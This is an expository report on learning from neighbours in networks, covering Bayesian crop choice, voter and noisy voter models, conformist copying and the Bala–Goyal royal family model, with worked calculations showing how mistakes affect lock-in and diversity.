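# Learning by copying neighbours: conformity, lock-in and the role of mistakes

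## What it means to learn from neighbours

Social learning means revising beliefs or choices in response to what other people do, how it turns out for them, and what they say. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of economic work on it. The survey observes that people who watch one another tend to converge on the same action, surprisingly often one with a low payoff, even when nobody punishes those who act differently. Philosophers study the same problem as network epistemology, which Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* describes as the study of how the structure of a social network influences the beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon. Mistakes can help, since someone who errs at least does something different, but they do so only in some models, depending on details that are easy to confuse.

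### Farmers and two crops

Every spring, a farmer chooses between two crops. Everyone knows that the old one succeeds in half of all seasons, but nobody knows whether the new one succeeds in 55 or 45 per cent. A success earns one unit of money and a failure earns nothing. Before planting, she looks at how the neighbouring fields did last year. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*, simulated 400 such farmers on a square grid, each watching the eight fields around her own.

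In the models, the farmer is an *agent*, the crop she plants in a season is her *action*, and what the harvest brings her is her *payoff*. Agents with different beliefs can take the same action. A farmer who gives the new crop a 49 per cent chance of being the good kind plants the old one, as does a farmer who gives it 5 per cent. A farmer's *neighbours* are the agents she observes, who need not be the people living closest to her. Observation can also be one-sided. For example, everyone may watch the big estate by the road while its owner watches only two fields. In *Learning about a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2010) studied pineapple growers in Ghana and used data on who communicated with whom to define each farmer's neighbours. After controlling for many possible confounders, they found that farmers moved their use of inputs towards that of neighbours who had been surprisingly successful.

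How far should one good harvest next door move her? The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If she gives the new crop a 40 per cent chance of being the good kind, her odds are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief on evidence, then takes one multiplication:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{bad})}$$

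The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It is 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, for a success with the new crop and 9/11 for a failure. A success and a failure therefore cancel, and only the surplus of successes over failures matters. Suppose she sees four good harvests of the new crop and one bad one. The surplus is three, so her odds become $2/3 \times (11/9)^3 \approx 1.217$, a belief of about 55 per cent. She expects more from the new crop than the old once her odds pass 1, so she switches. With a surplus of two, her odds would have been 0.996 and she would have kept the old crop.

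The multiplication is valid only if each harvest is independent evidence. If one hailstorm flattened five fields, she has seen something closer to one failure than to five.

### What a neighbour reveals

In the example, the farmer sees both what her neighbours planted and how it did. This is the most convenient case, because the harvest has the same likelihood ratio whatever the neighbour's reason for planting the crop. Bala and Goyal simplify further by assuming that farmers learn from results but draw no conclusions from the choices themselves, though a cleverer farmer might. In the model of *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026), people learn directly from friends who tried a risky action and succeeded or failed, and indirectly from friends who never tried it, since those friends may have held back because they had received bad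 news.

Often people can see only what their neighbours do. The farmer notices the new crop in the next field but never learns the yield, so she has to infer what her neighbour knew when planting it. If the neighbour was acting on a single private trial plot, the choice reveals that the trial succeeded and carries the full likelihood ratio of 11/9. If the neighbour was following the crowd and would have planted the new crop whatever the trial showed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the farmer learns nothing from the choice. (A run of people who all sensibly ignore their own evidence in this way is an *information cascade*.) So when only actions are visible, it matters whom one's neighbours were watching. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) compares this with a benchmark in which an agent sees her neighbours' private evidence directly. In the benchmark, once her own set of neighbours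 is fixed, the links among the people who chose before her make no difference to how well she does. When she sees only actions, those links affect what she can infer.

Neighbours may also state their beliefs. These statements are in some ways the most misleading source of information, even though they seem the richest, because a neighbour's "60 per cent" may already reflect what the farmer told her last year, or what both of them heard from a third person. Zollman judges it extraordinarily difficult to account for this overlap with full Bayesian reasoning. Many models therefore have agents follow a simpler rule, either adopting the belief that most of their neighbours hold or averaging their neighbours' degrees of belief. Both rules count the same information several times and give well-connected people more weight than their evidence deserves.

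### Who observes whom

A network is *connected* if information can travel from any agent to any other through a chain of neighbours. Two valleys with no contact between them can be treated as two separate problems. A few shapes recur among connected networks, and an example with twenty farmers is enough to show how they differ.

- In a *ring*, each farmer observes the two beside her. News from the farm directly opposite has to pass along ten links.
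- In a *complete network*, everybody observes everybody, and all news is one link away.
- In a *star*, one farmer in the middle observes all the others, and each of them observes only her. Any two of the outer farmers are two links apart, and everything that passes between them goes through the same person.
- *Islands* are groups whose members all observe one another, with only a few links between groups. Two islands of ten, joined by a single pair of farmers who watch each other across the gap, leave nobody more than three links from anybody else.
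- A *ring with a royal family* is a ring plus a small set of agents whom everyone observes. Bala and Goyal, who coined the name, had in mind the few large farms and research laboratories that all farmers follow, or the one or two magazines that all consumers read. The traffic is lopsided. With a single royal farmer, her harvest is one link from everyone, but if she watches only the two fields beside her own, she is still ten links from the farm on the far side.

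The shape that spreads news fastest is not necessarily the best one for learning. According to Zollman's survey, even whether more connections help or hurt the spread of reliable beliefs depends on what kind of thing the group is trying to learn.

### Ways of ending up alike

*Conformism* is the outcome in which all agents settle on the same action. *Diversity* is the presence of more than one action in the population at the same time, and it is transient if it later disappears. Neither term implies a motive, and quite different motives can lead to conformism.

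The farmers may copy, planting what they see others plant without asking how well it did. They may all have learned from the same evidence, or from different evidence that supports the same choice. Or they may gain from matching, for example if the only mill in the district takes whichever crop most people grow. A *conformity payoff* is a reward for matching one's neighbours, separate from how good the action is. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lists four standard explanations of uniform behaviour. Three are conformity payoffs: sanctions against deviants, practical gains from doing as others do (such as driving on the same side of the road), and a taste for fitting in. The fourth is communication about which action is better.

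They argue that uniformity is rigid when people benefit from conforming, and becomes more so as more people join, but that people who all follow a little shared information may all change course when a little more arrives.

An outsider who sees only the number of adopters over time can sometimes tell why people adopt. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compared three accounts of how an innovation spreads: people adopt on contact with an adopter, once enough others have adopted, or once the adopters' results convince them. If people adopt through contact alone, adoption can't keep accelerating after half the population has adopted, however much people differ in susceptibility. Under the other two accounts, it can. The test is limited because Young assumes a large population that mixes at random, and he says that a fixed network makes the dynamics much more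 complicated. He also notes that a person who adopts once enough others have may be maximising her own payoff, so the adoption curve won't always separate a copier from someone who benefits from matching others.

### States that nobody leaves

Suppose all 400 farmers plant the old crop, but the new one is better. They learn nothing about the new crop from their harvests, so they keep the same beliefs and continue planting the old one. In this state, called *lock-in*, all agents take an inferior action and nothing in the model makes them leave it. Lock-in can occur even if every farmer knows the new crop is better, as long as the conformity payoff is strong enough that no one wants to switch first.

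Lock-in is a special case of an *absorbing state*, a state that a random process never leaves once it enters. Everyone planting the better crop can also be an absorbing state, but that isn't a problem.

In a simple example, three farmers each observe the other two. Every season one of the three, drawn at random, picks one of the others at random and plants whatever that neighbour planted. Suppose one farmer grows the new crop and two grow the old. With probability 1/3 the new-crop farmer is drawn and can only copy an old-crop neighbour, so the new crop disappears. With probability 2/3 an old-crop farmer is drawn, who copies the new crop half the time. The number of new-crop farmers therefore falls to zero, stays at one or rises to two, each with probability 1/3. If two farmers grow the new crop at the start, the number falls to one, stays at two or rises to three, again each with probability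 1/3.

Once no farmer grows the new crop, it cannot return, because there is nobody left to copy it from. The same is true of the old crop once all three farmers grow the new one. Both states are therefore absorbing, and the farmers reach one of them after three seasons on average. If only one farmer grows the new crop at the start, it takes over with probability 1/3, whether it is good or bad. Quality doesn't affect the result because the farmers never look at a harvest.

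Now let the farmer who reconsiders slip with probability 1/100 and plant the crop she did not intend. When all three grow the old crop, a slip brings the new one back, on average once in a hundred seasons. About one time in three the newcomer then spreads to everybody. Neither unanimous state is absorbing any more, and one possible mistake, however rare, was enough to change that. (It does have to be possible in both directions. If the seed merchant sometimes delivers new seed by accident but never old seed, "all new" remains absorbing, and the farmers sooner or later end up there for good.)

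In the long run, the farmers in this process all grow the same crop in about 97 per cent of seasons, and those seasons are split evenly between the two crops. Mistakes keep conformity from becoming permanent, but they produce very little diversity. Anyone who claims that mistakes "keep diversity alive" should therefore specify whether they mean that conformity is never permanent or that farmers often grow different crops in the same season.

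### Kinds of mistake

The slip in the example is a *tremble*, an unintended action that the agent takes with a small probability unrelated to anything she knows. Two other kinds of error are often loosely called "noise" too.

A *payoff-sensitive mistake* is less likely the larger the loss it causes. In the most common version, each extra unit of loss divides the odds of the mistake by the same factor. If a mistake that loses one unit has odds of 1 to 9, a mistake that loses two has odds of 1 to 81. Such a mistake still carries some information, because people seldom take an action they know to be terrible, so somebody seen taking it probably did not think it so bad. People do seem to err in roughly this way. *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016), a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks, found that 96 per cent of decisions were best replies to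 the current situation, and that departures were rarer when they led to larger losses.

*Communication noise* is an error in what agents see or hear of others, not in what they do. For example, a neighbour's crop succeeds but the farmer hears that it failed. If one report in ten is reversed, the likelihood ratio of a reported success falls modestly, from 1.22 to about 1.17 (0.54/0.46). If the report passes through ten people who each reverse it one time in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.02. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2019) analysed long chains in which messages mutate at random or fail to get through. They found a sharp threshold in the number of separate chains an agent needs: agents with access to enough chains learn fully, and agents with fewer learn nothing.

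These errors can have opposite effects, so confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. Among the 400 farmers locked into the old crop, a tremble that puts new seed in one field is an accidental experiment. Its harvest is exactly as informative as that of a deliberate experiment, and everyone who watches the field can learn from it. Among the three copiers, the same tremble produces a new adopter to imitate but no knowledge. Communication noise never puts a new crop in the ground, but it can keep people from agreeing. In the model in *Consensus and Disagreement* (Banerjee and Compte, 2022), people who pass opinions along without error reach consensus, while noisy transmission makes some disagreement unavoidable. Even a little noise leads them to put substantial weight on their own first opinions, which increases the disagreement.

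Trembles and payoff-sensitive mistakes are both errors in action, but they can also lead to different long-run predictions. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, recall a result that James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 about games with several equilibria, which are states where no single agent gains by changing her action. By choosing how the chance of a mistake varies from state to state, a modeller can make any of those equilibria the one that prevails in the long run. A prediction that depends on "small random errors" therefore needs a sound account of where the errors come from.

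Two questions apply to any model of people who learn from their neighbours: whether the agents converge, and what mistakes change. The three copiers always converge, but they can converge on either crop. Trembles make their agreement temporary, though still common, and don't make them more likely to agree on the better crop.

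## Copying without looking at payoffs

The three farmers who copied one another at random were a small instance of the *voter model*, in which each agent occasionally reconsiders and adopts the action of a random neighbour. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) remark in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* that such agents lack any self-confidence. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury studied the model in 1973 as a model of two species competing for territory, and Richard Holley and Thomas Liggett gave it its current name in 1975.

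The voter model is useful as a baseline, rather than as a full account of farmers' behaviour, because it shows which patterns can be explained without learning. These include complete agreement, long spells of near-agreement and sudden swings from one action to the other.

### Why the copiers end up alike

In a finite connected network, all the farmers are certain to end up growing the same crop. While both crops survive, at least one old-crop farmer observes a new-crop farmer, because the network is connected. She may be the next to reconsider, and she may copy that neighbour. The same may then happen to another old-crop farmer, and with N farmers it takes at most N − 1 such steps in a row to leave only the new crop. Such a run is very unlikely in a large population, but its probability never falls below some fixed positive number, so the two crops can't coexist for ever.

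Each farmer's crop can also be traced back to a neighbour, then to that neighbour's neighbour, and so on, along a random walk over the network. When two farmers' walks meet, they merge. Once all the walks have merged, every farmer's crop descends from a single farmer at the start. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) explains that the time to consensus is closely tied to the time these walks, one from each farmer, take to merge.

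Who is that single ancestor likely to be? Suppose observation is mutual, and call the number of an agent's neighbours her *degree*. Take a farmer with ten neighbours who disagrees with a neighbour who has only two. Both reconsider equally often, but the second picks the first half the time, and the first picks the second one time in ten. So the poorly connected farmer gives way five times as often. If each farmer counts in proportion to her degree, 10 against 2, the expected gains and losses cancel exactly. The degree-weighted share of an action therefore stays the same on average, and since it must end at 0 or 1, its starting value is the probability that the action takes over:

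$$P(\text{new crop takes over}) = \frac{\text{sum of degrees of new-crop farmers}}{\text{sum of degrees of all farmers}}$$

Where all degrees are equal, as in a ring or a complete network, this is the initial share. But in a star of twenty farmers, the one in the middle has 19 links out of a total of 38 (each link is counted at both ends), so if she alone plants the new crop, it has a one in two chance of taking over. Sood and colleagues show that the chance is one half for a star of any size.

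This influence depends on who starts the encounter. In a variant known as the *invasion process*, the randomly chosen farmer instead imposes her crop on a random neighbour. A farmer's weight is then one divided by her degree, because farmers with many neighbours have crops imposed on them more often. The farmer in the middle of the twenty-farmer star prevails with probability 1/362 (calculated here from the rule of Sood and colleagues). *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review of the field, traces the difference to the fact that a randomly chosen neighbour tends to have a high degree, so well-connected farmers are often copied in the voter model and often converted in the invasion process.

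When some agents watch others who don't watch them back, each agent's weight becomes the fraction of time that a long trail, traced back from copier to copied, spends with her. If everyone in the ring of twenty also watches one royal farmer, and she watches only the two farmers beside her, a crop that only she grows at the start has about a 30 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, by a calculation made for this report. In a plain ring, the chance is 5 per cent for any one farmer's crop.

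Sood and colleagues also let one action be slightly better, meaning that agents who take it reconsider a little less often. A lone adopter's chance of converting everybody is still proportional to her degree, so the better action is less likely to take over if it starts with a poorly connected agent.

### How long agreement takes

A *round* is the time in which each agent reconsiders once on average. Sood and colleagues find that a complete network of N agents that starts evenly split takes about N ln 2 rounds to become uniform, or 277 rounds for 400 farmers. If only one of the 400 starts with a new crop, that crop usually disappears quickly, so the network becomes uniform in six or seven rounds on average. In the rare cases where the new crop takes over, it needs about 400 rounds.

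Shape can change these times enormously. In a ring the time grows as N², and on a square grid as N ln N. In a star it's a matter of a few rounds, because everyone keeps copying the same person. For networks with uneven degrees and no other structure, Sood and colleagues obtain the complete-network formula with N replaced by an *effective population size*:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{(\text{mean degree})^2}{\text{mean of squared degrees}}$$

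A few agents with very many neighbours greatly increase the denominator, so the population reaches agreement as fast as a much smaller one would. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018), a short review, describes two stages on such networks. After a brief adjustment, each action is about as common among well-connected agents as among poorly connected ones. The shares then drift randomly for a long time until everyone takes the same action. In one simulation by Sood and colleagues, with 200,000 agents, all those with more neighbours than average began with one action and all the others began with the other. The adjustment took 1.8 rounds, and consensus came after 1,742. This was a single run, but a complete network of the same size would need about 139,000 rounds on average from an even split.

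Islands have the opposite effect. Sood and colleagues find that if two complete groups have many links between them, their shares soon converge and then drift together, whereas with about one cross-link per agent the two groups drift more or less separately. With fewer links still, the groups can disagree for a long time. Suppose two islands of ten farmers, joined by a single pair, have each settled on a different crop. Each farmer in that pair copies across the link one time in ten, and the crop she copies spreads to her whole island about one time in ten. With two islands, it therefore takes roughly fifty rounds for one to convert to the other's crop (a rough estimate made here), while a complete network of twenty needs about fourteen rounds to reach agreement from an even split. The diversity is still transient, although to a visitor each island would look like a settled community with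 its own custom.

### Ants with two food sources

*Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (Kirman, 1993) proposes an explanation for a behaviour that had puzzled entomologists. Ants faced with two identical food sources concentrated on one of them, and after a while switched to the other. People choosing between restaurants do something similar. Kirman explained this with a simple random process of recruitment, in which an ant sometimes follows another ant and sometimes changes source on her own. Herding is then simply the long-run behaviour of this process, and he proposed the same explanation for herds and "epidemics" in financial markets.

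The voter model with spontaneous changes added is called the *noisy voter model*. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, count at least four groups of researchers who studied it largely unaware of one another, including chemists interested in catalytic reactions. The spontaneous changes are trembles, since they don't depend on anything the agent knows. The model differs from those in which agents tremble but otherwise choose their best reply in a game.

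The diversity that random flips produce can be calculated in a model with a complete network of N agents. Each agent copies a randomly chosen other agent at rate h and flips to the opposite action at rate a, where a rate is the average number of events per unit of time. Diversity is measured by q, the long-run probability that two particular agents differ. The derivation below is original to this report and only requires adding up the effects of the events that change q.

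- Flips: either agent may flip, so flips occur at rate 2a. Each turns agreement into difference or difference into agreement, and q changes at rate 2a(1 − q) − 2aq, which is 2a(1 − 2q).
- Copying: when one of the two copies, she picks the other with probability 1/(N − 1), and then they agree for certain. If she picks a third agent, she differs from the other with the same chance q as before. Copying by either of them therefore lowers q at rate 2hq/(N − 1).

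In the long run the two effects balance:

$$2a(1-2q)=\frac{2hq}{N-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{a(N-1)}{h+2a(N-1)}$$

For N = 3 this agrees with the figure of about 97 per cent unanimous seasons for the three trembling farmers. With 101 agents and h = 1, calculations made here give:

| Flip rate a | Chance that two agents differ | Share of time when all 101 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 61% |
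| 0.01 | 0.33 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | practically none |

The largest possible value of q is one half, the value it would have if agents chose by tossing coins. So one error for every ten acts of copying removes almost all of the effect of imitation.

The middle row is a dividing line because of how the population splits its time between two states. In the first, everyone plants the old crop, and in the second, all but one agent do. The population moves from the first state to the second at rate Na. It moves back at rate a + h, since everyone the lone dissenter could copy plants the old crop. The two flows must balance, so the population spends Na/(a + h) times as long in the second state as in the first. This ratio is below 1 if a is less than h/(N − 1), and above 1 if a is greater.

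The same comparison works at every later step. Write P(n) for the long-run chance that exactly n agents plant the new crop, and c for a(N − 1)/h. Then

$$\frac{P(n+1)}{P(n)}=\frac{(N-n)(c+n)}{(n+1)(c+N-n-1)}$$

and the top of the fraction exceeds the bottom by (c − 1)(N − 1 − 2n). If c is below 1, the probabilities fall from both ends towards the middle, so the population is mostly near-uniform. If c is above 1, they rise towards the middle and the population is mostly mixed. At c = 1, which for 101 agents and h = 1 means a = 0.01, every split from 0 to 101 is equally likely. Carro and colleagues state the same threshold in its large-population form, h/N.

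Below the threshold the population swings from one action to the other, as the ants did. When all N agents take the same action, one of them switches at rate Na, and the new action takes over the population with a probability of about 1/N. The population therefore changes sides at a rate of about a, regardless of its size or how readily its members copy. At a = 0.001 each agent copies about a thousand times between swings. Someone who observed only a hundred rounds would probably see a firm consensus and might well give a false explanation for it.

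The threshold depends heavily on population size. If people make one mistake for every ten thousand acts of copying, a village of a hundred is almost always unanimous, while a city of a million is thoroughly mixed.

### The threshold on uneven networks

Before Carro and colleagues, the usual approximation for networks gave the threshold h/N regardless of who observed whom. They derived a better one:

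$$a_c \approx \frac{h}{N}\left(\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\bar{k}^2}+1\right)$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the mean degree and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of the degrees. Uneven networks need more mistakes to stay mixed. The authors simulated 2,500 agents with a mean of eight neighbours on three kinds of network. In one the links were random. Another grew a few highly connected hubs, and in the third every agent had either 4 neighbours or 50. The threshold on the third was almost three times as high as on the random network. (The formula predicts a ratio of about 3.2, by a calculation made here.)

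The bracket in the formula equals the mean of the squared degrees divided by the square of the mean degree, so the threshold is h divided by the effective population size that Sood and colleagues use for consensus times. The network in which individuals have 4 or 50 neighbours has an effective size of about 690 instead of 2,500. Hubs make the population behave like a smaller one, which speeds up agreement and makes it harder for mistakes to break that agreement up.

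The approximation replaces the real network with a complete one whose links are weighted in proportion to the degrees of the agents they join, so it loses all local detail. It consistently overstates how far the population strays from an even split, and Carro and colleagues say it can't account for networks with strong structural correlations, such as a tendency for agents of similar degree to be neighbours. It also gives a poor estimate of how often neighbours disagree at intermediate error rates.

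The threshold also shrinks towards zero on uneven networks as the population grows. According to *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018), this remains true when some agents are *zealots*, who never change their action. The paper identifies two changes to the model that would produce a threshold even in a very large population. One is ageing, where agents become slower to change their action the longer they have kept it. The other is nonlinear copying, where the chance of adopting an action is not proportional to the number of neighbours who take it.

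### Copying the majority

Anthropologists had been studying a nonlinear rule since 1985, when Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson introduced *conformist transmission*. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, compare it with random copying. If 60 per cent of people do something and the next generation copies at random, 60 per cent of that generation will do it too. Conformist copiers favour what is common, so the share might rise to 65 per cent. They are not rewarded for conforming. In Henrich and Boyd's account, following the majority is a rule of thumb that uses a behaviour's popularity as a clue to its usefulness.

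In the standard version, each newcomer observes three people chosen at random from the whole population. If all three agree, she does as they do. If they split two to one, she adopts the majority action with probability 2/3 + D/3 and the minority action with probability 1/3 − D/3. At D = 0 this is random copying, and at D = 1 she always follows the majority. (A negative D makes her favour the minority.) Let p be the share of people taking an action. *Model 5*, a tutorial on conformist bias, multiplies the chance of each possible trio by the chance of adoption and adds up the results:

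$$p' = p^3+3p^2(1-p)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{D}{3}\right)+3p(1-p)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{D}{3}\right)$$

The terms without D add up to p, which leaves a change of

$$p'-p = Dp(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the more common action spreads until the other disappears. At D = 0.2, a share of 60 per cent grows to about 61 per cent in one generation. Even at D = 1 it grows only to 64.8 per cent, so Henrich and Boyd's illustrative jump to 65 per cent is slightly more than three role models can produce.

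Without mistakes, then, the action that starts with a majority takes over. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, prove a similar result for any number of actions. The action with the largest initial share takes over, even if that share is well below half, and more than one action survives only if there is an exact tie for first place. The initial ranking need not reflect quality, so conformist copiers can end up just as wrong as random ones. But a small initial lead almost guarantees an action's success in a large conformist population, while it would barely help in the voter model.

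Now add mistakes. In each generation an agent ends up, with probability m, taking the opposite action to the one she meant to copy. Mistakes alone change the share by m(1 − 2p), because the more common action has more people to lose. For small D and m the two effects simply add, and what follows is calculated here:

$$\text{change in } p = Dp(1-p)(2p-1)+m(1-2p) = (2p-1)\,[\,Dp(1-p)-m\,]$$

An even mix is always a resting point, because 2p − 1 is zero at p = 1/2. Its stability depends on the bracket, which is about D/4 − m near that point. Suppose the new crop's share drifts slightly above half. If m is greater than D/4, the bracket is negative and the share falls back to half. If m is less than D/4, the share grows until the bracket is zero, at p(1 − p) = m/D. For small m, the minority share is then about m/D.

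If D = 0.2 and m = 0.01, the threshold is 0.05, so an even mix is unstable. The population moves until about 94.7 per cent of farmers grow one crop and 5.3 per cent grow the other (the approximation m/D gives 5 per cent). Even if the less common crop is better, it does not spread, although a few farmers try it in every generation. Mistakes would have to become five times as frequent to restore an even mix.

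### Why size matters in one model only

D/4 does not depend on the number of agents. *Model 5* points out that the recursion assumes an infinite population, but that is not the only reason. When D is zero, the formula above reduces to m(1 − 2p), which draws the share towards one half for any positive m. Random copying has no average effect on the share, but it pushes the share in a finite population of voters towards zero or one because, by chance, a few more people copy one way than the other. In a larger population these chance differences cancel more completely, so a smaller error rate is enough to overcome them. Conformist copying pushes towards the majority on average, with the same force per person whatever the population size, so the error rate needed to resist it stays the same.

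Population size still affects how long a majority lasts. A finite conformist population below the threshold can also change sides, but only if a long run of accidents overcomes the majority's influence and brings the population to an even split. With D = 0.2, m = 0.01 and 100 agents, an even split is several hundred times less common than a 5 per cent minority (an approximate calculation made for this report), and with 1,000 agents it practically never occurs. Increasing the population therefore makes the voter model more diverse, but makes a conformist majority more secure, whether it is right or wrong.

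### Groups with different customs

Henrich and Boyd were mainly interested in why neighbouring groups keep different customs even though people move and marry between them. If 5 per cent of each group learn from the other group instead of their own, the difference between the groups soon disappears under random copying. (Henrich and Boyd say it shrinks by 5 per cent a generation, but it should be 10, since each group moves 5 per cent of the way towards the other.) Conformist copying can preserve the difference, because it keeps customs learned from the other group in a small minority.

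Mixing between two groups with opposite majorities has the same mathematical form as mistakes, so the groups can't stay different if the mixing rate exceeds D/4. The actual limit is lower, about D/6 by a calculation made for this report, because both groups can also drift in the same direction. At 5 per cent mixing, the groups can stay different only if D is at least about 0.3.

Whether people conform that strongly is uncertain. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) reviews experiments on adults, some of which find conformist copying and some of which don't. In one study, children of three and four went against the majority unless it was unanimous, but by seven they conformed strongly. Researchers have also reported conformist copying in birds and fruit flies, which have nothing like the variety of human customs. Earlier modelling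 by Thomas Morgan and Bill Thompson found that if everybody shares a bias towards one behaviour, that bias tends to override conformist copying unless the copying is strong. Manning and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between groups more plausibly last because people reward those who follow the local custom or punish those who don't.

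## Learning from neighbours' results: the Bala–Goyal model and the royal family

In the voter model, people copy their neighbours' crops without looking at the harvests, so a better crop has no advantage. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) provides the standard model of people who do look at results. They see what their neighbours did and how it turned out, and they weigh this evidence correctly. They still all end up making the same choice, which is sometimes the worse one.

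### What the agents see and do

An unknown *state of the world* determines how well each action pays on average. Each agent starts with a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. Beliefs can differ between agents, but nobody rules out any state completely. In every period each agent then goes through the same steps:

1. She takes the action with the highest expected payoff in this period, given her belief.
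2. She gets a random result, which depends on the action and the state.
3. She sees the actions and results of her neighbours.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own result and theirs.

The main example is the farmers' choice between the old crop and the new one. The new crop succeeds with probability π > 1/2 if it is good and 1 − π if it is bad. The calculations below use π = 0.6, so each success of the new crop multiplies a farmer's odds that it is good by 3/2, and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. As before, she plants it when her odds are above 1.

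Bala and Goyal make two simplifying assumptions. Agents are *myopic*, meaning that they never take an action just to find out how good it is. They also draw no conclusions from their neighbours' choices, even when a neighbour keeps planting the new crop after several failures and so has probably seen good harvests elsewhere. Without these assumptions, each agent would have to work out what the others know and whether to leave the experimenting to them, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of the network.

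A farmer who ignores such clues loses information but does not distort the information she uses. She counts each harvest she sees only once, so she avoids the double counting that occurs when people pass on their beliefs.

### Why everyone ends up earning the same

In a connected network, all agents expect the same payoff in the long run, with probability 1. This is Theorem 3.2 of the 1996 working paper, and the proof takes four steps.

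*Each agent's belief settles down.* A Bayesian cannot expect her own belief to rise tomorrow, because then she would have raised it already. Suppose her belief that the new crop is good nevertheless swung between 40 and 60 per cent for ever. If the price of a ticket that pays one unit when the crop is good always matched her belief, a gambler could buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.60 again and again. But these prices make every bet fair, and fair bets can't guarantee unlimited profit, so the swings must die out. (Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*, and this is the idea behind the theorem that bounded martingales converge.) The limit need not be the truth, and it can differ from agent to agent.

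If an agent takes an action infinitely often, the payoff she expects from it approaches its true average payoff. By the law of large numbers, the average of her results approaches that true average, so the probability she gives to any state in which the action has a different average payoff falls to zero.

*In the long run, nobody earns less than someone she observes.* Suppose Ann keeps planting a crop that pays 0.5, while Ben, whom she observes, keeps planting one that pays 0.6. She sees all of Ben's harvests as well as her own, so she learns what both crops pay. Since she always chooses the crop that looks best, she would switch to Ben's.

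Ann earns at least as much as Ben, Ben earns at least as much as anyone he observes, and so on along the chain. In a connected network, one chain leads from Ann to any other agent and another leads back, so each earns at least as much as the other. They must therefore earn the same.

It follows that two actions with different payoffs can't both survive. Any diversity between them is transient, even though nobody copies and nobody gains from matching. (Two actions that pay exactly the same can last side by side in different groups.)

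But no step of the proof compares the surviving action with one that nobody takes. Ann switches to the better crop because Ben is growing it. If everyone plants the old crop, everyone earns 0.5, and the theorem holds just as it would if everyone earned 0.6.

### How a better crop disappears

A single farmer who gives the new crop a 65 per cent chance of being good has odds of about 1.86 in its favour. If her failures ever outnumber her successes by two, her odds fall to 0.83 and she goes back to the old crop. She then learns nothing more about the new one, so she never returns to it. If the new crop is in fact good, her successes minus her failures follow a random walk that rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. The probability that such a walk ever falls k below its starting point is (0.4/0.6)^k. For k = 2 this is 4/9, so she has a 44 per cent chance of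 permanently abandoning the better crop.

Whether seeing more harvests helps depends on when people plant. Suppose a thousand farmers with this same belief all observe one another. If they plant at the same time, they produce a thousand results in the first season before any bad news can put them off. They would abandon the crop only if fewer than 500 of them succeeded. The expected number is 600, so this practically never happens. But if they plant one after another, each seeing all earlier harvests, their joint record is a single random walk, and they again have a 44 per cent chance of abandoning the crop.

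*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies people who choose one after another, such as customers who read all past reviews before picking one of two products. This is a *bandit problem* (named after slot machines), a repeated choice between options whose payoffs people discover only by trying them. The paper proves that the probability that all but a few customers choose the worse product does not shrink to zero as the number of customers grows. This holds for customers who go by average ratings, for pessimists and for moderate optimists.

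Complete records would be enough for people to find the better action if evidence kept arriving regardless of what they did. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a benchmark in which each newcomer has a private signal about which action is better and also sees the signals of everyone before her. Signals accumulate, and people eventually choose correctly. The farmers, however, get no new evidence about the new crop once they stop planting it.

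Any finite society of myopic farmers can fail in this way. Some finite run of failures would make even the most optimistic farmer give up the new crop, and there is a small but positive probability that every farmer has such a run at the start. Bala and Goyal therefore study infinite societies, in which learning can be certain, to find out which features of a network make failure unlikely in a large finite society.

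### Five farmers whom everyone watches

An infinite number of farmers live along a line, and each observes herself and the farmers on either side of her. Everyone also observes the same five farmers, the royal family. The new crop is good, and at the start every farmer is mildly optimistic about it. If μ is her initial belief, Bala and Goyal's condition is

$$\frac{1}{2}<\mu<\frac{1}{1+p^2},\qquad p=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

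with all beliefs at least some fixed distance inside these limits. For π = 0.6, p is 2/3 and the upper limit is about 69 per cent. Everybody therefore plants the new crop in the first season.

If all five royal farmers fail, each farmer sees at most three successes, from her own field and the two beside it, so failures outnumber successes by at least two. Her odds fall to at most 4/9 of their initial value. Since they began below 9/4, they are now below 1. Every farmer therefore switches to the old crop after one season, and no one plants the new crop again.

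The probability of this is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, and it does not shrink as the society grows. An infinite number of farmers tried the new crop that season, and 60 per cent of them succeeded. Anyone who had counted all the results would have known the crop was good, but no farmer saw more than eight harvests.

The upper limit on beliefs matters because a more confident farmer could keep planting the new crop despite the royal family's failures. By the same arithmetic, a royal family of four fails together more often, about 2.6 per cent of the time, but its failure puts everyone off the new crop only if nobody starts out more than 60 per cent sure of it. A royal family of ten fails together only about once in ten thousand trials, but its failure would discourage even farmers who were up to 94 per cent sure.

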